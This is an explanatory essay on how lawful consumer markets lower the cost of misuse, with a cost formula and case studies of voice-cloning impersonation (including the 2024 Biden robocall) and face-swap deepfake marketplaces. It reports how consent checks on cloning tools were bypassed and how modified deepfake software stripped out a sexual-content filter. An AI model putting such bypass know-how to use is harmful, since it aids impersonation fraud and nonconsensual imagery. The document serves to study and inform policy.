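# How legitimate consumer markets lower the cost of misuse

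## How a mass market can lower the cost of misuse

People who commit fraud, stalk a partner or break into computers often use products that companies built for someone else, such as phone-monitoring apps for parents, photo editors and hobby drones. Lawful customers have usually paid most of the cost of creating these products. A consumer subsidy is the part of a tool's development or running cost that lawful customers pay and a misuser therefore doesn't. Its size varies greatly between tools, and for some it is zero.

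The idea rests on the difference between fixed and marginal cost. Fixed cost is the cost of creating a tool, including salaries, research and failed versions. Marginal cost is the cost of one further use. Software tends to have a high fixed cost and a very low marginal cost, so the number of people sharing the fixed cost matters. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), a paper on the economics of hacking, defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. An application with 10,000 users is cheaper to break than one with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times cheaper. An attacker who bears the fixed cost alone therefore needs many victims or a few rich ones, while someone who misuses a finished consumer product needs neither.

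### What one successful misuse costs

Development is only one of the things a misuser pays for. Misuse cost means all that a misuser must spend for one successful misuse, and it breaks down as follows:

misuse cost = (D + P + C + L + M + E) / s

- D is the misuser's share of the tool's development cost, paid directly or through the purchase price.
- P is whatever else the seller charges.
- C is computing: processors, storage and network capacity.
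- L is labour and skill, including the time spent learning the tool.
- M is the cost of collecting the money, or of getting paid at all.
- E is the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught times the damage that being caught would do.
- s is the share of attempts that succeed.

The terms above the line are costs per attempt. (A payment company's cut, which it takes only from successful payments, strictly belongs outside the division.)

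Several of these parts have had market prices for years. In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of the trade among online criminals, Thomas, Huang and colleagues listed $1,500 for a year's use of a kit for breaking into web browsers, $25 a month for 150 network addresses to hide behind, and $1 to $2 to have people solve a thousand CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Banks willing to handle high-risk card payments took 10 to 20 percent of each transaction and held back a fifth of the money for one to three months. Labour and skill are harder to price. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) proposed tracking a "basket" of typical attacks over time, as statisticians track a basket of groceries to measure inflation. They suggested recording how much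 AI reduces the time, effort and knowledge needed for each stage of an attack.

The success rate is easy to overlook because no seller lists it with the price. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, reports daily prices for the text-message verifications that a fake account needs. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large supplier's phone numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. If suppliers also charge for failures, then at the average US price of 26 cents, one working account would cost about $1.24 from the first supplier and 29 cents from the second.

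Suppose a tool for imitating documents costs $10 million to develop, and 1,000 forgers want it. If only the forgers pay for it, each must pay $10,000. If a million lawful customers also want it, each buyer's share falls to about $10, a consumer subsidy of roughly $9,990 per forger. Without the lawful customers, the tool might never be built, since 1,000 forgers would struggle to find one another and raise the money.

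Suppose that each forger makes 100 attempts, that everything apart from development costs $20 per attempt, and that one attempt in ten succeeds. A successful forgery costs $1,200 without the lawful customers and about $201 with them. Each forger's share of the development costs falls by 99.9 percent, but the cost of misuse falls by only about 83 percent because the subsidy does not reduce the other $20 per attempt. The subsidy also changes which countermeasures are worth trying. Doubling the price of the tool now adds $1 to the cost of each successful forgery, while halving the success rate adds $201.

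### Four routes from lawful demand to cheap misuse

A mass market can lower the cost of misuse most directly by paying for research. For instance, customers who buy voice cloning software for narration help pay for a tool that impersonators can also use. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) makes the same point about hacking, where attackers can spend less on developing their own AI capabilities by using those that developers built for ordinary work and defence.

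High sales volume also makes hardware cheaper. For example, video gamers' demand for graphics cards lowers the price of processors that can also generate images. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which those already spending heavily get more for their money. Large investors reach a new capability first, which gives defenders some time before smaller investors, including misusers, reach it.

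Third, companies and hobbyists can lower the cost of misuse by releasing code and models for free. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the maker's control. The maker has already paid the fixed cost, so users pay only to adapt the model. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that cheaper adaptation will, on balance, make malicious use worthwhile for more people, although defenders benefit from the same savings.

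Finally, misusers can rent the services that lawful businesses rely on, such as hosting, sign-in systems, advertising and card payments, instead of building their own. Thomas and colleagues report that in records of more than a million purchases from online pharmacies that advertised through spam, 95 percent of customers had paid by Visa or Mastercard. No criminal could afford to build a worldwide card network like these. Some of the fake-account suppliers in the University of Cambridge data use virtual phone numbers from companies that sell them in bulk to businesses.

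Sellers have little reason to correct any of this through their prices. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that when AI models make hacking easier, the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, and companies do not fully count those costs when they decide what to release and to whom.

### Would the misuse have been as cheap anyway?

A lawful market lowered the cost of misusing a tool only if the misuse would have cost more without that market. The fact that a tool is cheap and has many lawful users does not prove this. Nobody can observe what the misuse would have cost otherwise, so the evidence has to come from the tool's history (who built it, who bought it first, and what misusers used before) and from comparison with similar tools that never had lawful customers.

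Misusers can build their own market first, so low prices for misuse don't always come from a legitimate market. Thomas and colleagues describe browser-attack kits and CAPTCHA-solving services as having no credible use outside crime, yet their prices were low. Criminals had specialised and sold to one another in bulk, which gave them economies of scale.

The consumer-subsidy explanation can also fail because states paid for the technology. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020) traces the internet, satellite positioning and all the major components of smartphones to US government programmes. If governments paid to invent a technology and private customers paid to refine it, consumers subsidised only the refinement.

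Consumer demand for a product may itself be demand for misuse. A company may market an app as entertainment while most of its buyers want nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Those buyers are splitting the cost among themselves, so it would be inaccurate to say that lawful customers are subsidizing them.

### Raising the cost again

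Companies and governments have three main ways to push misuse cost back up, and each acts on different terms of the formula.

Platform policy means the rules that a host, app store, social network or tool maker sets and enforces on its own service. Removing a tool from a store makes it harder to find, which adds to labour. Deleting fake accounts before they earn anything lowers the success rate. A compute limit restricts the processors or processor time available for a use, which raises the computing cost. Monetization friction is an obstacle at the point where money changes hands, such as a lost card processor, a closed account or a compulsory paid tier. It mainly raises the cost of collecting money. A compulsory paid tier also raises the tool's price and, if the payment carries a real name, the expected penalty. Often the obstacle affects the tool's supplier, and then the misuser's cost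 rises only if the supplier charges more, serves fewer people or closes.

Arrests affect only the expected penalty. Thomas and colleagues considered them effective but too rare to rely on. After Russian police arrested the alleged author of the leading browser-attack kit in 2013, a series of competing kits replaced it.

All three kinds of intervention can hurt lawful users. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and a restriction is not worthwhile if it prevents more use than misuse. Blunt measures look especially poor when the lawful market is large. In the invented example, a $5 surcharge on every customer would cost lawful users $5 million and add 50 cents to the cost of a successful forgery. Because of the tradeoff, Anderljung and Hazell favour targeted measures, such as identity checks on customers likely to cause harm,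 and only where the potential harm is high and other remedies fall short.

Judging whether an intervention worked requires looking at price, volume, traffic, duration and displacement, because any one of these can mislead on its own. Price is the closest measure of the cost of misuse. Thomas and colleagues found that the price of a thousand fake accounts rose from roughly $30 to $500 when Google began to require phone verification. A later block on free internet phone numbers, together with limits on some mobile carriers, added another 30 to 40 percent. But prices also rise when more people want to buy. In the month before 61 national elections, the University of Cambridge researchers saw the price of fake accounts rise by 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, probably because influence campaigns were stocking up. A higher price is a good sign only if the number of misuses or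 sales stays flat or falls. Data on traffic to a supplier's website are easier to obtain than data on volume, but less informative because many visitors never buy.

How long an intervention's effect lasts matters because suppliers recover. In 2008 network operators cut off McColo, a hosting company that served some of the largest spam operations. Spam fell by more than 35 percent, but over the next five months the spammers moved to other hosts. Twitter once disabled several million fake accounts before their makers could sell them, and the sellers were selling accounts again within two weeks. The spammers' move is an example of displacement, in which misusers or their suppliers switch to another tool, host or payment method after an intervention. A legal ban can also cause displacement. After Russia outlawed registering accounts on behalf of others, suppliers stopped selling verifications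 for Russian numbers in September 2025 but kept selling them for other countries' numbers.

Payment controls worked better in the spam trade. Three banks handled payments for 95 percent of the web addresses advertised in spam, and pressure from brand owners in 2011 and 2012 disrupted sellers for months at a time. Sellers had far more trouble finding a new bank than a new host.

### Cronin's argument about open innovation

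Cronin (2020) makes the broadest historical case for the idea in *Power to the People*, a book about terrorists and insurgents. Cronin distinguishes closed periods of innovation, in which states and scientific elites restrict new technology (nuclear weapons, radar), from open ones, in which anyone can buy, alter and repurpose it. Cronin argues that open innovation repeatedly arms people whom no state intended to arm. They seldom want the most advanced device. T. X. Hammes (2020), reviewing the book in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, writes that they look for weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and effective.

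The central example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 for civil engineering. Railways and mines wanted so much of it that governments hesitated to restrict it, and in Oregon it sold for 36 cents a pound. Hammes reports that the vast majority of the 1,291 bombings in Cronin's data took place within 150 miles of an explosives factory. Because the factories existed for lawful customers, this is about as close as the historical record comes to a test of whether lawful demand subsidises misuse. But industrial regions also had labour conflict, so the locations of the bombings cannot fully separate the effect of supply from that of motive. Hammes adds that regulation reduced bombings in Europe, while in the United States, which did not regulate, they continued until the country dealt with the grievances behind them.

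The book's other main example, the AK-47 rifle, is a poor example of a consumer market lowering costs, because it became cheap without one. The Soviet state developed it in secret, and state-backed production in countries such as China, Egypt and Poland made it plentiful.

Drones are a much better example of a mass market lowering the cost of misuse. Law, Avant and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XII-14*, a set of reviews of Cronin's book with her reply, retell its account of University of Virginia students who printed a drone and navigated it with an Android phone instead of an expensive navigation system. The project took about thirty hours and cost less than $2,500. Texas A&M Stories' *Weaponized commercial drones are creating new challenges for national security efforts* (2026) describes the threat as evolving rapidly. Antonia Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety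 to Catch Up*, reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has built AI into combat and daily operations. V. S. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to have a subtler effect, lowering barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning while also improving counterterrorism tools.

Reviewers doubted how far the historical cases apply to newer technologies. Matthew Ormsbee, a US Air Force captain, objected in his *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of *Power to the People* that dynamite and the AK-47 were lethal from the start, so moving from them to social media and 3D printing is a considerable leap. A tool's original purpose matters little to the question of who paid for it, but matters more to how much effort misuse takes, because someone misusing a messaging app must supply labour that an explosive largely replaces. Jennifer Spindel,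 in the roundtable, points to an Islamic State recruiter who reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with one young woman, which took enormous labour even though the calls cost almost nothing. Spindel also notes a change that favours defenders. Nobel had no record of who used dynamite, whereas drones from the Chinese company DJI sent their location to the manufacturer at every launch.

Deborah Avant objected to Cronin's remedy, which relies on states for control. She argued that careless regulation could stifle good uses, since low cost and ease of use also benefit legitimate users, and that states abuse technology themselves. She also asked why Cronin singled out these two weapons.

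Cronin replied that the book is about how non-state actors innovate, that it does record abuses by governments, and that it focuses on dynamite and the Kalashnikov because of their outsized effect on political violence. The book also examines explosives that failed to spread in the same way, such as guncotton and gelignite. This answers Avant only in part, because cases chosen for their large effects can show how an open technology comes to arm people but not how often that happens. On policy, Cronin calls for a "middle way" between repressive state power and the American habit of leaving the market alone. Hammes's review explains more specifically that, because profit drives the spread of these technologies, Cronin would put profits at risk by holding companies accountable for telling the public about the dangers and by regulating them.

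## Voice cloning: from narration tools to impersonation calls

Voice cloning software uses a recording of a person to produce new speech in their voice. Its makers sell it for narration, dubbing and automated phone calls, and an impersonator can buy the same product at the same price. Unlike the AK-47, the leading tools were built by private companies for sale. It is harder to establish how much this market has lowered the cost of impersonation, because people were impersonating others over the phone long before the software existed.

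### How the software copies a voice

A speech model learns from recordings of many people how written text corresponds to sound. It also learns to represent a voice as a list of numbers that capture features such as pitch, accent and rhythm. To clone someone's voice, the software works out those numbers from a sample, then uses them to generate speech in that voice from any text the user types. Training is the expensive step, and the company does it once. The sample can be short because it only has to supply what distinguishes one speaker from the rest.

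Voice cloning now needs much shorter audio samples. In January 2023 the London start-up ElevenLabs asked for more than one minute of audio, according to ForkLog. By July 2026 its competitor Speechify accepted clips of 5 to 60 seconds, as UCLA law students found while preparing the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which asks US authorities to act against Speechify. A closer copy may still need more audio. In 2024 a GZERO Media journalist who paid $22 for ElevenLabs' "professional" cloning had to upload at least ten minutes of speech. But a rough copy is often enough for a phone call, and once a few seconds of audio will do, anyone who has posted a video is at risk, as well as actors and politicians with hours of speech on record.

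Voice cloning was free at first, so its price has not fallen in the same way. ElevenLabs initially let any registered user clone a voice. In early 2025, NBC Miami reported, a clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at four other companies. Speechify was one of the four, but by July 2026 it had moved cloning from its free plan to one advertised at $19 a month. The Consumer Federation of America says Speechify always charges for a full year and gives no refunds, which would make the minimum payment $228. The plan does cover a lot of speech, since its 7,200 credits come to two hours at the free plan's rate of 600 credits for ten minutes.

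### Who pays for the software

Publishers use cloned and synthetic voices for audiobooks, studios for dubbing and games, and video makers for voice-overs. People who are losing their speech to illness can keep a version of their own voice. Speechify's founder started the company to help with his own dyslexia.

ElevenLabs is the largest seller for which recent figures exist. Its annual recurring revenue (a year's subscription income at the current rate) was $700 million in November 2026, according to one person who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*). The company had reported $600 million in September. Synthesia, a London AI video company, had yearly revenue of about $140 million in January.

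Much of this money no longer comes from narrators and hobbyists. When it announced a new finance chief, ElevenLabs (2026) reported that large organizations accounted for 55 percent of its revenue, up from 40 percent a year earlier. In a later announcement, ElevenLabs (2026) attributed much of its growth to automated agents that talk to customers for insurers, banks and telephone companies, and that now handle more than 15 million conversations a week. An insurer has no use for a copy of a private person's voice, but it helps pay for the speech models, and the company says improvements to those models reach its customers immediately. Businesses that don't clone anyone's voice are therefore increasingly subsidizing voice cloning for consumers.

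The subsidy for voice cloning came from investors at first. ElevenLabs had announced only $2 million in early funding by January 2023, when strangers began using its days-old tool to imitate celebrities. Hardly any lawful customers can have paid for the tool by then. Investors had funded it because they expected such customers, so the misuse was still subsidized by lawful demand, though that demand was only anticipated.

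Without voice cloning, a fraudster who wanted to imitate a famous voice needed a skilled mimic. For a private person's voice there was practically no alternative, because nobody sells impressions of private people. Yet many fraudsters never needed a likeness. NBC Miami points out that "grandparent scams", in which a caller claims that a family member is under arrest or hurt, predate the technology. A distressed voice on a bad line was enough to convince some victims. Cloning therefore gives some fraudsters an imitation they could not otherwise have bought, while for others it may only raise the share of calls that succeed, by an amount nobody has measured.

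### The celebrity clips of January 2023

In late January 2023, users of the anonymous forum 4chan posted clips that imitated Joe Rogan, Ben Shapiro, Emma Watson and others making racist and homophobic remarks, as Vice first reported. Many posts mentioned ElevenLabs, according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023), and some users complained that the company had already banned them. ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" but gave no details.

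Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) lists three measures: creating custom voices would require a paid account, the company would ban accounts that others reported for harmful content, and it would release a tool for recognizing AI-generated audio. PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities* reports that ElevenLabs blamed "free anonymous accounts" and wanted a further layer of identity verification. The company also claimed that it had always been able to trace a clip to a particular user, but tracing a clip to an anonymous free account does not reveal who made it.

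A fee of a few dollars adds almost nothing to what a misuser spends. Requiring a payment card matters more, because it attaches a name to the account, which raises the expected penalty, and makes bans more effective. A banned user must pay again and perhaps find another card, whereas a free account can be replaced within minutes. Neither effect is likely to deter a criminal who already holds stolen card details. I therefore expect that the change deterred forum pranksters far more than organized fraudsters, but there is little evidence either way, since only ElevenLabs could have counted the misuse before and after.

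### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-documented misuse of the tool came a year later, from a paid account. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's Democrats received a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, later admitted arranging the calls.

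The fullest account is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications. Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance on a Saturday morning and received two versions of the audio 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. On Sunday evening a calling company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour, displaying the phone number of a local Democrat who had nothing to do with them.

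In an NBC News interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, said the audio took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer put his total spending at about $500 and valued the resulting media coverage at $5 million. On those figures, each call cost about five cents and the software accounted for 0.2% of the total. Nearly all of the $150 paid for the magician's time and skill. A tenfold increase in ElevenLabs' price would have added only $9.

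The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, which on paper outweighs everything else in the formula. The agency verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the case was serious. The fine is 12,000 times what Kramer says he spent, so a one-in-12,000 chance of having to pay it would have doubled the expected cost of the operation.

In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, to which the voter suppression law did not apply. That November a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and barred him from similar conduct nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that he refused to pay either the voters or the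 FCC. The criminal trial was still a penalty, since he risked decades in prison, but fines deter people only to the extent that they expect to pay them.

They must also expect to be found. According to the magician's declaration, Kramer said after the calls that nobody could trace them because the number was false. An industry group traced them through the phone network to the carrier, Lingo Telecom, and investigators then followed the chain of companies back to Kramer. The payment card played no visible part in the tracing. ElevenLabs banned the account behind the audio, but Fortune (2024) could not establish whether the company had given the card details to the authorities. Those details would in any case have pointed to the account holder, and Kramer had hired someone else to make the recording.

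Kramer's fine was for the false caller ID. The law against this applies regardless of what a call contains, so he could have faced a similar fine for hiring a human impressionist. The FCC did not confirm until February 8, more than two weeks after the calls, that its existing restrictions on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI-generated ones.

The regulator had more leverage over Lingo, because a carrier cannot operate if other carriers won't connect its calls, much as spam sellers could not operate without a bank. It warned Lingo to stop carrying unlawful robocalls and told all other US carriers they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo failed to act within 48 hours. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers' identities more thoroughly.

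### How well consent checks work

In March 2025 the US consumer group Consumer Reports published a test of six voice cloning products, in which its staff tried to copy a colleague's voice from existing audio. The group concluded in its announcement, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. The prices and results below come from NBC Miami's report on the test.

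| Company | Price of a clone | Consent check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $5 | Ticked box | No real obstacle |
| Lovo | Free | Ticked box | No real obstacle |
| PlayHT | Free | Ticked box | No real obstacle |
| Speechify | Free | Ticked box | No real obstacle |
| Resemble AI | $1 | Live recording | Testers got past it easily |
| Descript | Free | Spoken consent statement | Difficult to fake without another cloning tool |

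Thomas Claburn, a reporter for *The Register*, adds that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript, the four companies that charged nothing, asked new users only for a name and an email address. The friction ElevenLabs introduced in 2023 therefore affected only its own customers, and anyone unwilling to give a card number could use a free alternative.

NBC Miami calls Descript's check somewhat effective, whereas IT Brew (2025) reports that Consumer Reports considered it easy to bypass. Both descriptions are fair, depending on what other tools are available. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* describes a separate test that used a competitor's product to defeat similar checks at Descript and the video company Veed. However strict Descript makes its check, the protection will be only about as strong as that of the most permissive cloning tool on the market.

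The closest thing to a retest covers only Speechify. By 2026 the company asked users to read a script aloud as well as tick a box, but the UCLA students found that it verified neither the reading nor the user's right to the voice. The software also voiced every scam message they describe trying, and repeated the New Hampshire message in a clone of Biden's voice. They cloned voices on a paid plan but could then use them on the free service. The complaint is an advocacy document, and its tests were chosen to support legal action. Still, the results suggest that 16 months after Consumer Reports published its test, Speechify's new check and higher price had changed little for anyone willing to pay once.

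The Consumer Federation of America argues that better checks, such as phone verification or identity documents, are affordable. But they would burden some lawful users. For example, a person who has lost the ability to speak and has only old recordings cannot read out a consent statement. A company could make exceptions, but someone would have to review each case.

Marking the audio avoids that problem because it requires no action from the speaker. ElevenLabs' synthetic audio must carry a machine-readable mark by December 2, 2026, according to *ElevenLabs hires OpenAI's Ashley Kramer as its first chief revenue officer* (Dina, 2026). A mark can help investigators and social networks, but it does little for a person who answers the phone unless the phone or the carrier checks for it during the call.

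### Models that anyone can download

Consent checks, bans, card payments and filters all depend on a company controlling access to the model, so none of them apply to someone who runs an open-weight voice model at home. That person only has to pay for a suitable processor and spend time getting the software working.

Withdrawing such a model has limited effect. Microsoft released an open-weight speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025 and removed the speech-generating code from its public repository in September, after finding that people had used it in ways the company had not intended. It could not recall the copies that others had already made. Downloaded models also keep working after their developer goes out of business. Proof News noted that Coqui, which built one of the cloning tools the outlet tested, appeared to be shutting down.

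Commercial companies also release open-source cloning models. Resemble AI, whose hosted product required a live recording in the Consumer Reports test, published one in May 2025.

Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, conceded to Claburn that open-source software complicates matters but thought pressing companies to do better was still worthwhile. The cost formula gives some support to that view. A website that clones a voice in a minute requires almost no skill, while installing a model takes patience and some technical knowledge. Stricter rules on hosted services would raise the labour cost for casual misusers, and some of them would give up. A fraud gang that makes thousands of calls can spread the cost of one technically capable member across them, and would probably switch to open-source software. It may not need to install a voice model at all, since some sellers of live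 face-swapping software include voice features.

Open-weight models also limit how much of today's cheap impersonation we can attribute to paying customers. If every commercial cloning service closed, people could still use the models they had already downloaded. The services now add mostly convenience and, for some voices, better quality.

### What the fraud statistics measure

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to Federal Trade Commission data cited by the Consumer Federation of America. These scams made up one in three fraud reports to the commission. Losses to government impersonation reported to the FBI rose from $394 million in 2023 to almost $798 million in 2025. People aged 60 and over reported losses of more than $7.7 billion to the FBI in 2025, an average of over $38,000 per complaint.

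None of these totals isolates voice cloning. Impostor scams include texts and emails as well as calls, and the figure for older victims includes many kinds of fraud that don't involve impersonating a relative. The comparison with 2020 starts more than two years before ElevenLabs opened its tool to the public, so some of the increase may predate the tool. The doubling in government impersonation fits the period of cheap cloning better, but a caller who claims to be from the tax office doesn't need to imitate a particular person's voice.

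Better reporting forms would solve only part of the problem. Victims often cannot tell whether they heard a clone, a recording or a good actor, and few have recorded the call. Even with a recording, detection software is often unreliable at telling real speech from synthetic, according to NBC Miami. Official counts of AI voice fraud could therefore be too low because victims did not recognize a clone, or too high because panicked parents mistook someone else's voice for their child's.

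## Face swapping: from hobby software to live video-call fraud

Face-swapping software replaces one person's face in a photo or video with another's, while keeping the original person's movements and expressions. Film studios use it for visual effects, and phone apps offer it for fun. It has mostly been misused to make nonconsensual intimate imagery, but more recently fraudsters have begun to use it to take on other people's faces in live video calls. Unlike the leading voice cloning tools, which companies developed for sale, the main face-swapping programs came from hobbyists who gave them away. It is therefore harder to say whether lawful customers helped fund the tools that misusers rely on.

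### Sexual fakes came early

Snapchat offered a face-swap filter in 2016. Such filters track the eyes, nose and mouth in the camera image and stretch a cut-out of another face over them. The result is funny but seldom fools anyone. Sexual fakes are older than these filters. According to VICE's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), users had for years pasted celebrities' faces onto porn performers with Photoshop and shared the pictures on Reddit forums.

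In late 2017 a Reddit user named "deepfakes" posted videos to one of those forums, using machine learning to swap faces, which others had done by hand. Fans soon set up the forum r/deepfakes. VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* reports that by mid-January 2018 people in such forums had built FakeApp, a program for users who could not run the code themselves. DeepFaceLab followed, the free program that most serious fakers came to prefer.

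This order of events counts against a simple consumer-subsidy story. Railways and mines paid for dynamite, and bombers took advantage of it. But people who wanted sexual fakes were among the first users of deepfakes, and they built the first easy program themselves. The phone apps had a large lawful audience, but they relied on a different technique, and there is no sign that their revenue paid for FakeApp or DeepFaceLab. Demand also stayed sexual for years. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) found that 98.5 percent of demand in the largest deepfake forum's market was for nonconsensual pornography. Those buyers mostly split the costs among themselves.

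Lawful money did pay for much of what went into the fakes. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that 60 of 141 software projects linked by forum members were connected to 43 academic papers, the oldest from 2001. Film and television supplied the faces. Actors made up 58 percent of the people most often depicted in the forum's videos, possibly in part because so much good footage of them exists. Gamers helped pay for the graphics cards. So sexual fakes would probably have cost about the same without a lawful market for face-swapping apps, but they would have cost far more without the research, the films and the graphics cards.

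DeepFaceLab also had lawful users. Its developers wrote in an academic paper that visual effects artists were its most common users, but the paper did not directly address sexual imagery. Timmerman and colleagues counted eight links from the program's download page to the deepfake pornography site MrDeepFakes, which the page recommended for technical help. They also sampled 30 YouTube deepfake tutorials and found that more than half linked directly to DeepFaceLab or its live-video counterpart. Someone who wanted to put a friend's face into a film scene was therefore a few clicks from the pornography site. The tutorials saved time for all users, whatever their purpose, so lawful users made misuse easier more through their labour than through their money.

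### Why a new face once took days

Users had to train the early programs from scratch on each pair of faces. In the usual design, an encoder compresses any picture of either person into a short description of pose, expression and lighting. Two decoders each learn to rebuild one person's face from such a description. To make the swap, the user feeds in a frame of person A and has person B's decoder rebuild it, which yields B's face with A's expression. B's decoder is trained only on B's face, so a new target requires new training.

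That meant every faker had to do a lot of work for each new target. Experienced forum members told beginners to collect between 3,000 and 15,000 pictures of the target, covering many angles and expressions, and then to clean and align them. According to Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*, an article on a later commercial product, a single video could take several days of training.

Newer programs work more like voice cloning software. A developer trains one model on many people, and it learns to separate identity from everything else. The program can then put a new face on any video using a single photo, with no further training. Each additional face takes almost no extra work, and private people are easier to target because most have at least one usable picture online, while few have 3,000.

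The one-photo tools still do worse on difficult scenes, such as a face in profile or partly covered by a hand. According to Han and colleagues, this split the market between quick "cheapfakes" at the bottom and skilled custom work at the top.

As with open-weight voice models, developers could do little about misuse once they had released the code. Roop, a well-known one-photo program, included a filter against sexual output, but Han and colleagues found nine modified versions, seven of which bypassed it. GitHub, which hosted DeepFaceLab's code, disabled the project's page in August 2024 for breaking the terms of service. By then, forum members had linked to 13 modified copies.

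### Reddit's ban and the rise of MrDeepFakes

Reddit banned r/deepfakes on February 7, 2018, when it had nearly 90,000 subscribers, and also closed the older Photoshop forums. Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter had announced bans within the previous week. VICE reported that members were looking for another platform before Reddit acted. MrDeepFakes opened eight days after the ban.

The ban seems to have reduced activity for a while. From the start of 2020 to August 2021, the MrDeepFakes forum averaged about 725 posts a month, roughly 9.5 percent of what r/deepfakes saw in its busiest month. This comparison overstates the ban's effect, since that month came at the height of press attention and interest would probably have fallen anyway. It also counts only forum posts, leaving out the other sites and chat groups people moved to.

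Any effect the ban had was temporary. Interest in sexual deepfakes took off in 2021, and by November 2023 MrDeepFakes hosted about 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views. Its members also now had a site whose owners welcomed them. Timmerman and colleagues found that repeated bans had led many members to see the site as the only place left to learn how to make deepfakes.

### What a custom fake cost

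In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Han and colleagues collected the site's public pages in October and November 2023. They gathered 8,198 forum threads and the details of nearly all the videos, but downloaded no images. They then read a random sample of 263 of the 830 public requests for paid videos, and searched all the paid requests and replies for prices.

Only 58 posts contained a usable price, because most bargaining happened in private. Prices ranged from $1 for a one-minute clip to $1,500, with an average of $87.50, and about a third were $100 or more. These were asking prices and offers, not completed sales. One moderator warned buyers that nobody could deliver quality for $10 to $50, but the moderator also sold videos and so had an interest in discrediting cheaper rivals.

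The $1,500 was a moderator's upper estimate for a scene that the moderator thought AI could not handle. The scene would have taken a film effects professional at least two weeks. The figure gives a rough idea of what faking video by hand costs, but it exaggerates how much AI saves on an ordinary scene because this one was unusually hard.

The software was free, so buyers were mostly paying for labour. About half the threads in the sections on sexual videos dealt with technical problems. Members saved each other work by sharing collections of face pictures, and they asked for money in only two of 711 such threads. Hardware was the other big cost, and some members rented processors or used free ones until Google barred deepfake training from its Colab service in 2022.

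More than 90 percent of the 707 buyers made just one public request. Nearly a quarter of the sampled requests stated a sexual motive. Some buyers wanted to humiliate the woman, and others saw themselves as patrons of an art. About 228 users answered requests, and one answered 531. A paid request usually got a reply within 16 hours. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, but one buyer asked for a video of someone described as the buyer's partner and reported getting it within a week, made from a few photos.

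Sellers still relied partly on ordinary payment companies. The site sold its own tokens for Bitcoin, but 35 percent of video descriptions carried outside links, and about half of those led to payment or subscription pages, including PayPal and Patreon. One of the forum's leaders complained that laws and the policies of companies like Patreon had made it hard to earn money, and that AI had made it harder by letting more people compete. Han and colleagues could not tell whether prices had changed.

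### What happened when the site closed

On May 5, 2025, a notice on MrDeepFakes said that "a critical service provider has terminated service permanently" and that data loss had made it impossible to continue. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) notes that the House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act the week before. The act makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI fakes, and requires websites to remove it on request. The timing suggests a possible link, but 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* could not establish which provider had left or why.

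Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, checked whether the users had given up or gone elsewhere. They tracked the anonymous forum 4chan and two other sites, which they do not name, from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each sexual-deepfake section with a mix of other pornographic sections on the same site, weighted to match the deepfake section's activity before the House vote. The gap that opened afterwards is their estimate of the combined effect of the vote and the closure.

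| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 |
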